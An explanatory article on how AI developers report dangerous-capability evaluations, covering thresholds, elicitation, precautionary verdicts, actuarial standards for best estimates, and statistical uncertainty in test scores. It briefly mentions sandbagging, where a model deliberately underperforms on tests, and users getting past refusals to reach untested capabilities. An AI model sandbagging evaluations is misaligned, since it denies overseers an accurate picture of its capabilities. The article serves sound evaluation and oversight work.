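# How AI developers report dangerous-capability evaluations from one model to the next

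## What do developers report about dangerous capabilities, and why does it change?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would enable catastrophic harm. AI developers mainly test whether a model can help with chemical or biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, or automate AI research, which could bring on the other dangers sooner. Several of the largest developers run these tests before they release a major new model. They publish the results with a verdict on whether the model has reached a level of capability that calls for stronger protections. The tests and standards behind these verdicts keep changing along with the models, which makes it hard for readers to compare one model's verdict with the next.

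Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues laid out much of the reasoning behind the practice in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They distinguished what a model can do from what it tends to do, and wanted tests of both. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including exploiting software vulnerabilities, deceiving people and acquiring weapons. They were concerned with harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. As a rule of thumb, they proposed that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its goals differ from its developer's. This rule explains why capability gets so much attention on its own.

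### From a test score to a safeguard

These tests often consist of ordinary tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the most advanced models, listed SWE-bench in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) among the tests that developers commonly used to judge how well a model works on its own. Each SWE-bench item comes from a real problem reported in open-source software. For example, a calendar program might give the wrong weekday for dates after 29 February. The model receives the program's code and the complaint, and has to write a repair. The item counts as solved if the repaired program passes a set of automated checks. The task is harmless, but a model that can repair unfamiliar software unaided has some of the skills that automated AI research would need.

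Suppose the model solves 70 out of 100 items. The evaluators then have to use their judgement to turn that 70% score into a capability estimate, a claim about what the model could do outside the test. They have to ask whether these problems were in the model's training data, whether it would do as well on a second run, and how similar repairing small bugs is to running a research project. The Forum concedes that benchmarks (standardised tests like this one) often relate only indirectly to real-world risks, and that developers often examine their validity too little.

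Next, the evaluators compare the estimate with a capability threshold, a level at which the developer has decided a model needs stronger safeguards. Most developers write their thresholds in words. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the lower of two thresholds for AI self-improvement when it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. No formula converts 70 repaired bugs into a fraction of a research engineer, so someone has to decide whether the model has reached the threshold, and that decision is the verdict.

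The verdict determines the safeguards. If a model reaches the level OpenAI calls High, the company must have safeguards in place before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, the company must also have safeguards in place during development, and must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends what to do, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

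### Where the verdicts appear

Developers set the thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says it introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted a framework that September. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve frameworks published by December 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Only nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds. Six other companies that had made the Seoul commitment, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published a framework when METR compiled its index *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

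Developers mostly publish their verdicts in system cards (some call them model cards), which come out with a model and report its evaluations. The verdicts can be very short. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it was treating all three models in the family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and that none of them reached High in AI self-improvement. A developer may treat a model as High as a precaution, because the evidence does not rule the capability out, whereas "does not reach High" is a claim about the model. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* that OpenAI also planned to publish separate reports on capabilities and on safeguards with each launch.

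Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a risk report every three to six months, independently of its model releases. The report covers every model that is publicly available on a cut-off date no more than 30 days before publication, and some that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic must assess how much risk remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. If it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed before, it must publish an analysis of that model without waiting for the next report. So someone following a single developer may read a conclusion about a model in a system card and then, months later, a fuller argument about the same model in a document with a different structure.

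### Why a score depends on how hard the evaluators try

Elicitation means evaluators' efforts to get a model's best performance on a test. They can write better prompts, let the model search the web or run code, give it more time to reason, allow it repeated attempts, or fine-tune it (train it further) on similar tasks. Each of these can raise the score with little or no change to the underlying model.

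Allowing repeated attempts can greatly change the reported result. If a model solves a task in 30% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the model solves the task at least once in ten attempts about 97% of the time. One evaluator can publish 30% and another 97% for the same model on the same task, and both can be correct. Which figure matters depends on the threat. An attacker who can easily check whether an intrusion worked can fail nine times and still succeed, but someone working through a long laboratory procedure, with expensive materials and no quick way to see what went wrong, probably cannot make that many attempts.

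Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and on a test a refusal can look like an inability. As METR points out, a user may later find a prompt that gets past the refusal and use a capability the test missed. Developers therefore often test a version of the model that rarely refuses. They also have to consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

The Frontier Model Forum says evaluators should try about as hard to elicit dangerous capabilities as a realistic attacker would, given the attacker's money, skill and tools. That standard changes because tools improve after a model's release. OpenAI therefore regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", meaning that the model can do at least this much and perhaps more. The Forum suggests leaving a margin for better techniques or treating results as valid only for a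 limited period. Weak elicitation most undermines rule-outs, which are claims that a model is below a threshold, and these can become outdated even if the model doesn't change.

### Four things that can change between two reports

The model, the test, its scoring, the threshold, and the kind of evidence the developer relies on can each change from one report to the next, though readers usually want to know about the model.

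Suppose a developer reports that Model A is below its threshold for automated AI research, and a year later reports that Model B has reached it. B may be more capable than A. But the two could be equally capable if the developer now allows ten attempts at each task instead of one. They could even have the same score on the same test if the developer has lowered the threshold from "can replace a senior researcher" to "can replace a junior one". The developer may also have used different kinds of evidence, judging A by a bug-fixing test and B by asking its own staff how much the model helps them. Any one of these four causes, or several together, could explain the change in the reported result.

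Two identical verdicts are just as hard to interpret. If B is far more capable than A but the developer has also raised the threshold, both models can be rated "below" even though B is more dangerous. This is arguably the worse case, because matching verdicts give readers no reason to ask questions. Published scores alone don't show which model is more capable, either. A fall from 90% on last year's test to 60% on this year's could come from a weaker model or from a stronger model on a much harder test.

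Such changes are common. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework from September 2023 to July 2026, five of them from 2026. A new version may leave the thresholds unchanged, but some revisions remove a whole category. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it split its Model Autonomy category into three parts and kept only AI self-improvement among the categories it tracks most closely. After that, it gave no further verdicts on Model Autonomy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework again.

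The kind of evidence developers report also changes, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as normal. A developer can start with a relative assessment, arguing that a new model is acceptable because it scores lower on biology tests than an older model the developer considered safe. Once a new model scores higher, that argument fails, and the developer may turn to a bottleneck assessment, which checks whether the model has the particular skills that experts think an attacker needs to succeed. If the model has those skills, the developer can simulate a large part of the threat. For instance, it can give novices a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task, let only some of them use the model, and measure the difference in performance.

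This is sensible because simulations are slow and expensive. But it means the evidence tends to change as a model gets close to a threshold, which is when a reader most needs to compare it with its predecessor. The relative assessment also relies on an earlier verdict, so an error in that verdict, or an unnoticed difference in how the developer tested the two models, directly affects the new one.

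Anthropic deliberately leaves the choice of evidence open. It states in its policy that it cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and it asks for a strong argument instead. The company acknowledges the drawback that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

### Good reasons to change a method, and the worry about them

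Some tests stop giving useful results. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. If one model gets 98% and its successor 99%, the successor may be slightly or vastly better, but the test has no items left that could show which. Developers then write harder items or find new tasks. A test can also become contaminated, which happens when its questions and answers end up in a model's training data and the score begins to measure memory. Removing the contaminated items may lower the score even though the model is no less capable.

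Better elicitation is another good reason to change an evaluation. If evaluators learn that a model performs much better with a new tool, continuing to test without it would understate what an attacker could do. Threat models, which describe how a harm could come about, also change. Experts may have identified the wrong bottleneck, so a model that fails the test could still help an attacker in a way nobody measured. A new ability, such as operating a computer through its screen, may also create a way to cause harm that older tests never covered. The Frontier Model Forum advises a separate assessment in such cases, even if the model looks weaker on the traditional tests.

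Finally, a developer may withhold details because they are hazardous. A precise description of which step in making a weapon a model can help with would be useful to people trying to make one. Anthropic allows itself to redact its risk reports for public safety, to protect trade secrets and privacy, and to meet legal obligations. It commits to disclosing that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason.

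These reasons are all real, but a developer can also use any of them to obscure an unfavorable result. Saturation is the clearest example. Suppose a developer has been arguing that its models are safe because they fail a certain test. A new model then passes nearly every item, and the developer retires the test as saturated. That description is accurate, but a report that mentions only the retirement omits the more important fact that the developer has lost its evidence of safety. The test may always have been too easy to indicate danger, but that explanation would be more convincing if the developer had given it while its models were still failing.

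A change of threat model can also make an alarming result irrelevant, and a redaction can keep outsiders from seeing whether the new test is harder than the old one. Outsiders may be unable to tell an honest revision from one made for convenience. Developers know the temptation to make convenient revisions. In its safety roadmap, a public list of goals for reducing risk, Anthropic says it will strive to avoid making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot meet it.

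### What consistency means

Keeping the method fixed would not help, because a developer that ran the same saturated test on every model for five years would tell its readers almost nothing. Consistency here means that readers can compare the new result with the old one on a common footing, and that when the method, threshold or evidence changes, the developer explains what changed, why, and how much it affected the result.

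Comparing models fairly and measuring each one well are conflicting aims. For a fair comparison, the Frontier Model Forum recommends prompting the models in the same way and testing them at similar stages of development. For an accurate picture of what an attacker could do, evaluators should use the best techniques available today, which nobody had when they tested the previous model. A developer can satisfy both aims by adding a bridging run, which scores one model under both the old and new methods so that readers can see how much of the difference comes from the method. That takes time and computing power, and it may be impossible if the old test has leaked or the old set-up no longer runs. A developer can keep every hazardous test item secret and still publish that it replaced the test, why it did so, and what last year's model scores on the new one.

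## What is a best estimate, and how do actuaries state one?

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 20 simulated network intrusions, and the model completes 12. The result supports the lower bound that the model can complete at least 12 of the 20 with these tools and this much effort. A lower bound is safe to publish because further testing can't undo those successes. But a model that could complete all 20 with better tools might have produced the same result, so the lower bound alone gives readers little idea of how dangerous the model is.

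A best estimate is the value or probability that the evaluators think is most accurate, with no margin for caution or optimism. After allowing for better tools and for the differences between simulated and real networks, they might estimate a 30% chance that the model is past the developer's threshold for cyberattacks. For a rule-out, they would need good reason to think that no realistic attacker could get the model past the points where it failed, so the eight failures matter more than the twelve successes.

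As a precaution, the developer may instead treat the model as past the threshold. This is a decision about safeguards, and the developer can make it while believing that the model is probably below the threshold.

Readers who mistake a lower bound for a best estimate will think a model is safer than its evaluators do. Mistaking a precautionary verdict for a best estimate usually has the opposite effect.

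### Precautionary verdicts since 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes the step as precautionary and provisional. Anthropic had not determined that the model had passed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but unlike with every earlier model, it could not clearly rule this out.

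OpenAI did much the same on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates software for its user. In the system card, OpenAI treated the agent as High in biological and chemical risk, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, again as a precaution.

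On 7 August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached Critical, the higher of its two levels, in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at that level. The August statement described the limits of OpenAI's evidence rather than the model, so it is hard to tell how far OpenAI's opinion moved between the two dates. A developer could say "cannot rule out" whether it put the probability at 5% or 90%.

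### How a probability becomes a verdict

A developer that adds stronger safeguards as a precaution is combining the probability that the model is dangerous with a preference between two possible mistakes. It could release a dangerous model without the safeguards (a miss) or apply them to a harmless one (a false alarm). A false alarm delays the release and blocks some legitimate users, such as biologists with ordinary questions about viruses.

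Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit and a miss causes a loss of 10, and let p be the probability that the model is past the threshold. Leaving the safeguards off has an expected loss of 10p. Putting them on has an expected loss of 1 − p, since they are wasted only if the model is not past the threshold. The two are equal when 10p = 1 − p, so p = 1/11, or about 9%. The developer should put the safeguards on if p is higher than that. More generally, if the loss from a miss is R times the loss from a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(1 + R).

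Two developers can agree on the probability that a model has passed a threshold and still publish opposite conclusions, because they weigh errors differently. For example, both might put the probability at 30% and count a false alarm as a loss of 1. The first developer thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so its expected loss is 3.0 without safeguards and 0.7 with them. It adds safeguards and treats the model as past the threshold. The second thinks a miss is only twice as bad, so its expected loss is 0.6 without safeguards and 0.7 with them. It leaves them off and announces that the model has not reached the threshold.

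A single developer's verdicts can mislead in the same way over time. With a cut-off of 1/11, an increase from 8% for one model to 10% for the next reverses the verdict, while an increase from 10% to 90% leaves it unchanged. The cut-off also depends on how well safeguards work. It is 1/11 if they prevent all the harm, as assumed above, but 1/6 if they prevent only half. A developer that lost confidence in its safeguards could therefore stop applying them to a model it still thought 12% likely to be dangerous.

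Developers could fix this by publishing the probability and the cut-off separately. The thresholds are vaguely worded, and one objection is that any probability that a model could "meaningfully help" a novice would therefore be a guess. But a developer that acts as a precaution has already judged the probability high enough to act on, and even "somewhere between 20% and 40%" would give readers far more information than the verdict does. Insurers have long had to put numbers on uncertain losses, and their actuaries follow written rules for doing so.

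### How actuaries state an estimate

At the end of each year, an insurer must state how much it still has to pay for accidents that have already happened. Some injured people have not yet filed claims, and some lawsuits will run for years. Managers may want a low figure because it raises this year's profit, or a high one because it leaves a cushion for next year.

Actuaries in the United States make these estimates under the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 43* (2007). An actuary must identify the intended measure, which is the quantity they are trying to estimate. It could be the mean of the possible outcomes, the median, a deliberately high figure, or the mean plus a margin. The Board does not accept "best estimate" as a sufficient description of the intended measure, because the phrase describes the source or quality of an estimate, not the quantity being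 estimated.

A best estimate can vary a good deal depending on whether it is the mean, the median or the most likely outcome. Suppose an insurer has a 70% chance of paying £10 million, a 25% chance of paying £14 million, and a 5% chance of paying £40 million after a bad court ruling. The median and the most likely outcome are both £10 million. The mean is 7 + 3.5 + 2, or £12.5 million. An actuary could honestly call either figure the best estimate.

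Dangerous-capability evaluations have the same ambiguity. A developer's best estimate might be the model's average score with today's tools, the score a skilled attacker could get from it a year after release, or the probability that the model has passed a threshold. If the developer relies on a staff survey, as Anthropic has for automated AI research, readers also need to know whether the developer treats the share of staff who answer yes as a probability or only as a rough indication.

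The Board calls the usual target the actuarial central estimate, which is an expected value over the range of reasonably possible outcomes. That range may leave out extreme events whose contribution nobody can reliably estimate. If the actuary in the example thought the 5% for the court ruling was a pure guess and left the ruling out, the mean would fall from £12.5 million to about £11 million.

The drafters gave two reasons for letting actuaries leave out remote outcomes. Many forecasts of claims from the Y2K computer bug proved far too pessimistic, and nobody can price "the next asbestos", a mass injury that no one has yet identified. Some commentators on the first draft objected that this would bias estimates downward, and others wanted the standard to favour caution. Opinions differed so much that the drafters dropped the idea of a default measure, which is why each actuary has to name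 one.

AI developers should not copy the exclusion. An insurer's estimate of its ordinary claims is still useful if it leaves out a new source of mass claims like asbestos. But dangerous-capability evaluations exist because of the extreme outcomes, so an estimate without them would omit most of what the evaluations are for. A developer that can't quantify some route to catastrophe would do better to name that route and say its estimate doesn't cover it.

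#### Keeping caution out of the estimate

Article 77 of Solvency II, the European Union's insurance rules, defines the best estimate as the probability-weighted average of future cash-flows, adjusted because money paid later is worth less today. The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, reproduces the article in *Calculation of technical provisions*. The insurer then adds a risk margin as a separate amount. In the example, ignoring the adjustment for when money is paid, the best estimate would be £12.5 million. With a risk margin of £1 million, the insurer would value its obligations at £13.5 million, and a reader could see how much of that was margin.

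Keeping the two apart also prevents people from adding caution twice. Suppose an AI developer's evaluators believe there is a 6% chance that a model is past a threshold, but report 12% to be safe. The company's leaders, who are already cautious, act on anything above 9%, so they impose safeguards they would have left off had they known the evaluators' real estimate. People can add optimism twice in the same way. US actuaries must use assumptions with no known significant bias, up or down, relative to the measure they have named, so they can give a deliberately high estimate as long as they label it as one.

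#### What an actuary must disclose

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 41* (2010) covers how actuaries communicate their results. An actuary must describe the methods, assumptions and data clearly enough that another qualified actuary could judge whether the work was reasonable. An actuary who is not independent of the matter must disclose this unless it is already apparent.

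For estimates of unpaid claims, actuaries give up to three dates: the date that separates paid from unpaid claims, the date of the latest data, and the last date on which they took in new information. A system card could similarly give the version of the model tested and the date of the tools used. An actuary must also disclose any shortage of time, staff or data that creates a significant risk that a deeper analysis would have produced a materially different result. AI evaluators who had only a few days with a model before its release often face that risk. An actuary who gives a range must explain its basis, because a range of reasonable estimates is different from a range of possible outcomes. The same distinction applies to the error bars on test scores.

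An actuary who reports again on the same issue and reaches a materially different result must make clear in the later report that the earlier result is no longer valid and explain why it changed. An actuary who updates an estimate of unpaid claims must also disclose any change of assumption, procedure, method or model that materially affects the estimate, and give the reasons as far as they are known. Even an actuary who keeps last year's method must consider whether it is still appropriate. Under the same rule, an AI developer would have to consider whether a saturated test was still appropriate before rerunning it and reporting another pass.

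The Actuarial Standards Board leaves a large gap, however, because it does not require actuaries to measure how much difference a change of method made. An AI developer that met this standard would have to disclose that it had replaced its bug-fixing test with a harder one, but not whether the new test lowered the score by 2 points or by 20. A bridging run would measure this difference, which is more than the standard requires. The omission may be easier to tolerate in insurance, where actuaries can eventually check the estimate against the actual claims.

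The Actuarial Standards Board has been revising its communications standard for several years. Its *Proposed Revision of Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 41* (2024) keeps the duty to withdraw and explain earlier conclusions. Under the proposal, an actuary who departs materially from a standard could still comply with it by stating the nature, rationale and effect of the departure. This would also be a good rule for a developer that departs from its own safety framework. The Board's *ASB Approves Third Exposure Draft of Proposed Revision of ASOP No. 41* set a deadline of 1 June 2026 for comments on a further draft.

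British actuaries work under Technical Actuarial Standard 100 (TAS 100), issued by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's regulator for audit and actuarial work. The standard is meant to let users rely heavily on actuarial information, including what it conveys about uncertainty (FRC, *Technical Actuarial Standard 100*, 2016). The current version took effect on 1 July 2023. Every member of the UK's actuarial institute must apply it (FRC, *General Technical Actuarial Standards (TAS 100) and Technical Actuarial Guidance (TAG)*). It includes a new duty to consider all relevant material risks that the actuary could reasonably be expected to know about (FRC, *FRC announces revisions to TAS 100*, 2023). The people who write AI developers' system cards belong to no comparable profession. They answer to their employer, and no professional body can discipline them for leaving out a material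 risk.

### Checking old estimates against claims

Insurers learn how good their estimates were by following the same group of accidents for years. Suppose that at the end of 2023 an insurer estimates that it will pay £100 million for accidents up to that date. During 2024 it pays £40 million of this, and at the end of the year it estimates that it still has £75 million to pay on those same accidents. The total is now £115 million, so the original estimate looks £15 million too low. The insurer leaves accidents that happened during 2024 out of the comparison, because including them would hide the error.

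The £15 million increase may have two causes. If the actuary changed methods during the year, and the old method gives a total of £108 million on the new data, then £8 million of the increase came from worse claims than expected and £7 million from the change of method. Running the old method on the new data is the insurer's version of a bridging run. Without it, nobody could tell how much of the increase came from each cause.

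One estimate that turns out too low proves little, but a run of them suggests that the insurer habitually underestimates. If each estimate were a true median and the years were independent, the chance that they would be too low in at least nine years out of ten would be about 1%. But a rise in repair costs or court awards affects several years at once, so the years are not fully independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker than the 1% figure implies.

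A checker can't score such a record without knowing whether the actuary meant the mean or the median. In the earlier example, actual payments would exceed the mean estimate of £12.5 million only 30% of the time, because the mean allows for a rare and very expensive outcome. If an insurer's estimates were too low in half its years, that would be a problem if it had aimed at the mean, but about right if it had aimed at the median.

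### What AI developers can check

Developers have no comparable record of catastrophes to check their estimates against. If a developer puts a 30% chance on a model being able to help with a biological attack and no attack follows, that doesn't show whether the estimate was right. The model may have been harmless, the safeguards may have worked, or perhaps nobody capable tried.

Developers can, however, check forecasts of test scores. Before testing its next model, a developer could publish a prediction that the model will solve 60% of a fixed set of intrusion tasks, with an 80% chance that the score falls between 50% and 70%. If it made ten such forecasts and only four scores fell within their ranges, readers would have reason to distrust the range in its eleventh. The forecast has to name the test and the amount of elicitation in advance, or the developer could adjust either one until the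 score fell within the range.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, pointed out that no such track records existed and worried that there might be too few generations of models to build them before a dangerous one arrived. OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Astra in seven months, so forecasts could accumulate quickly. But its cybersecurity verdict rose from a precautionary High to Critical over the same period, which gives some support to the worry.

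Retesting old models would come closer to what insurers do. Suppose a model scored 40% at its release and scores 55% on the same tasks a year later, with the tools available by then. The first evaluation fell 15 points short of what the model could be made to do. A developer that repeated this for several models would learn how far its release-day results usually fall short, and could use the average shortfall to turn the next model's lower bound into a best estimate. Developers could do this without waiting for a disaster, but retesting has the same practical limits as a bridging run and doesn't show how well scores on the tasks predict success in a real attack.

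### How far a lower bound can fall short

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, worked out how the shortfall depends on the quality of the tests. In their model, danger runs along a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples, and evaluators report the highest level that any of their tests detects. The tests at each level y have a sensitivity r(y). High sensitivity means a good chance of catching a model that can reach that level. If the model's true level is T, the probability that evaluators report a level no higher than some value x is

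F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to T.

The formula gives the chance that every test between x and T misses. If the sensitivity is k at every level, it becomes exp(−k(T − x)), and the average shortfall levels off at about 1/k. The reported level is then about 2 units too low on average when k is 0.5, and about half a unit too low when k is 2.

Two equally dangerous models can therefore get different verdicts if evaluators test them with different sensitivities. Suppose the threshold is at level 6 and both models have a true level of 7. If evaluators test the older model with a sensitivity of 0.5, the formula gives them a 39% chance of noticing that it is past the threshold. If they have raised the sensitivity to 2 by the time they test the newer model, the chance is 86%. The most likely outcome is that they judge the older model to be below the threshold and the newer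 one to be above it.

Bova and colleagues also simulated evaluators who have good tests for moderate dangers and poor ones for severe dangers. They set a threshold at level 5 and let a model's true level rise to 10. When the tests were weak but equally sensitive at every level, the chance of never noticing that the model had crossed the threshold was just under 10%. That chance rose to about 40% when sensitivity dropped sharply above level 6, as it might if nobody had the time or money to build harder tests. It rose above 80% when they put the threshold above the level where sensitivity dropped, even if the tests for lower levels were very good.

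These percentages illustrate a mechanism and do not describe any real developer. The model leaves out false positives, so its evaluators can never overstate danger, and it measures every kind of danger on one scale. Its creators think their strong assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and they found it hard to infer the sensitivity of real evaluations from published results. Readers therefore can't correct the score in a system card by looking up k and adding 1/k. But the model does show that a lower bound alone leaves out how likely the tests were to detect more danger if the AI had it.

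### Declaring the assumptions

Until someone can measure that sensitivity, a developer's claim that a model is below a threshold rests partly on assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, want regulators to make developers publish and justify those assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications.

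For a model that already exists, they list three assumptions: the evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm; the test tasks are good enough stand-ins for the dangerous ones that a model that fails the test could not do the real thing; and the evaluators have elicited the model's capabilities adequately. The second assumption is demanding. A rule-out based on bug repair, for example, would need bug repair to be indispensable to automated AI research. If a model could speed up research by some other route, failing the test would not show that it was unable to do so.

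A developer that wants to rule out danger in its next model must also assume that a milder, precursor capability will appear before the dangerous one, and that the gap between them will be wide enough for its tests to catch the precursor in time. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can rigorously justify either assumption at present, because researchers have no good way of predicting which capabilities will arise first or how far apart they will be.

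They are more hopeful about testing for misuse by people than for harm that AI systems cause on their own. Evaluators can give themselves an advantage over an ordinary malicious user, for instance by fine-tuning a version of the model that has had no safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. If the evaluators still can't get dangerous help from the model, such a user probably can't either. They have no such advantage over a model acting on its own, which might find routes to harm that no human has considered or deliberately do badly on the tests.

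The second part of Barnett and Thiergart's proposal is much harder for developers to accept. They think development should stop if evaluations reveal unacceptable danger, and that for high-risk systems it should also stop if experts do not judge the assumptions very likely to hold. A developer whose best estimate was only 2% could not proceed on that number alone. In terms of the earlier calculation, this nearly amounts to treating a miss as so much worse than a false alarm that almost any unexplained doubt justifies stopping. Since they also think many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified, their rule would probably halt a good deal of work on advanced AI. Someone who thinks delay does serious harm will reject it. Barnett and Thiergart would reply that the 2% was calculated from the assumptions in question, so it can't justify relying on them.

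A developer could adopt the publishing part without the stopping part. If each system card listed the assumptions behind its conclusion in the same order, a reader could compare two cards and see which assumptions had changed. For instance, the reader might find that the developer ruled out danger in last year's model by assuming that attackers would make only one attempt at each task, and dropped that assumption this year.

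## How should the uncertainty in an evaluation result be reported?

Evaluators can calculate one part of their uncertainty, the sampling error, from the test results. The model would probably have scored a little higher or lower on different items, or on the same items run on another day. Other errors, such as weak elicitation, can't be seen in the results, so evaluators have to judge how large they might be.

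### Comparing two scores

The usual measure of sampling error is the standard error, which is roughly how far a score tends to fall from the model's true rate, the score it would get on an unlimited number of similar items. If a model solves a share p of n independent items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that solves 60 of 100 items, that is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 4.9 percentage points. A range of 1.96 standard errors either side of the score contains the true rate about 95% of the time, so evaluators can report 60% with a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 70%.

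Suppose the developer's next model solves 68 of a different 100 items, with a standard error of 4.7 points. The standard error of the difference is √(4.9² + 4.7²), or about 6.8 points. The new model scored 8 points higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +21 points, so the new model may be much better than the old one or slightly worse.

Evaluators can learn more by giving both models the same 100 items and comparing the results item by item. Suppose both models solve 58 of the items, neither solves 30, the new model alone solves 10, and the old model alone solves 2. The scores are still 60% and 68%, but the standard error of the difference falls to about 3.4 points, and the interval now runs from about 1 to 15 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired comparison where practical, because models tend to find the same items hard.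 A developer that changes its test between models loses this advantage unless it adds a bridging run.

Miller, who works at Anthropic, also gives a formula for the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect. Under assumptions he considers reasonable, a test needs about 1,000 independent items to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models. Tests of dangerous capabilities can have far fewer items, because each item may be an elaborate simulated attack. By the same formula, a test with 20 items can reliably detect only differences of about 21 points or more.

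### When a model never succeeds

When a model solves nothing, p is 0 and the standard formula gives a standard error of 0, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated many small evaluations in which they knew the true success rate, and found that the usual intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 items, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval. Standard software can compute both, and both still work at 0% and 100%.

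If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails 10 independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 26%. So after 10 failures in 10 attempts, evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 26%.

Zero successes in ten attempts is weak support for a rule-out, because the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is still 26%. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. When no attempt succeeds, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so evaluators would need about 300 failed attempts to bring it down to 1%. A developer that reports a score of 0% should therefore also report the number of attempts and the upper limit.

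### Items that resemble each other

All these calculations assume that the items are independent. But evaluators often write several versions of one problem, or several questions about one laboratory procedure, and a model that gets one of them right will probably get the others right too.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how the uncertainty in a test score changes when problems share a template, using school mathematics problems. Problems from the same template were variants of each other. When a test had 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of its score across draws of problems was 2.7 points. It rose to 9.2 points when the test had ten problems from each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide for both tests, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

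The standard correction multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items from each source and ρ is the correlation between items from the same source. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the mathematics problems. With ten problems per template, the multiplier is about 7.7, so 100 problems provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the bug-repair test, come from only 12 software projects, but ρ was typically about 0.03 there and the effect was much smaller.

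Evaluators can usually estimate this correlation from the test itself. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for it tripled the standard error. This method fails if the items come from only a few sources, but Qiu got much better intervals by taking the correlation from earlier results. A developer could likewise use results from its previous models.

### Repeated runs and best-of-k scores

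A model can solve an item on one run and fail it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in 12 set-ups, running all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks ten times in each. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. Scores still varied when the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in how the models choose words. If a new model beats the old one by 2 or 3 points in a single run, the difference may therefore be due to chance.

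Averaging several runs reduces the noise from randomness in the model's answers, but not the noise from the choice of items. In one of Miller's examples, running every item twice cuts the variance by a third and running every item six times cuts it by five-ninths, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Evaluators sometimes count an item as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, which is best-of-k scoring, or pass@k. If they made m attempts at an item and c of them succeeded, the usual estimate for that item is

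pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that include at least one success. With 2 successes in 10 attempts and k = 5, it is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The evaluators then average over the items.

Readers can't work out a best-of-k score from the average single-attempt score. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts. The actual figure was 52.9%, because it almost never solved some tasks. It solved only 15.5% of tasks on all five attempts.

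If every attempt fails, the pass@k estimate is 0% for every k, even though ten failures are compatible with a 95% chance of at least one success in ten more attempts. Intervals for best-of-k scores are also harder to get right. Qiu's corrected intervals worked well for single attempts but contained the true best-of-16 score only 76% of the time when the problems came from ten templates.

### Accuracy on the test and beyond it

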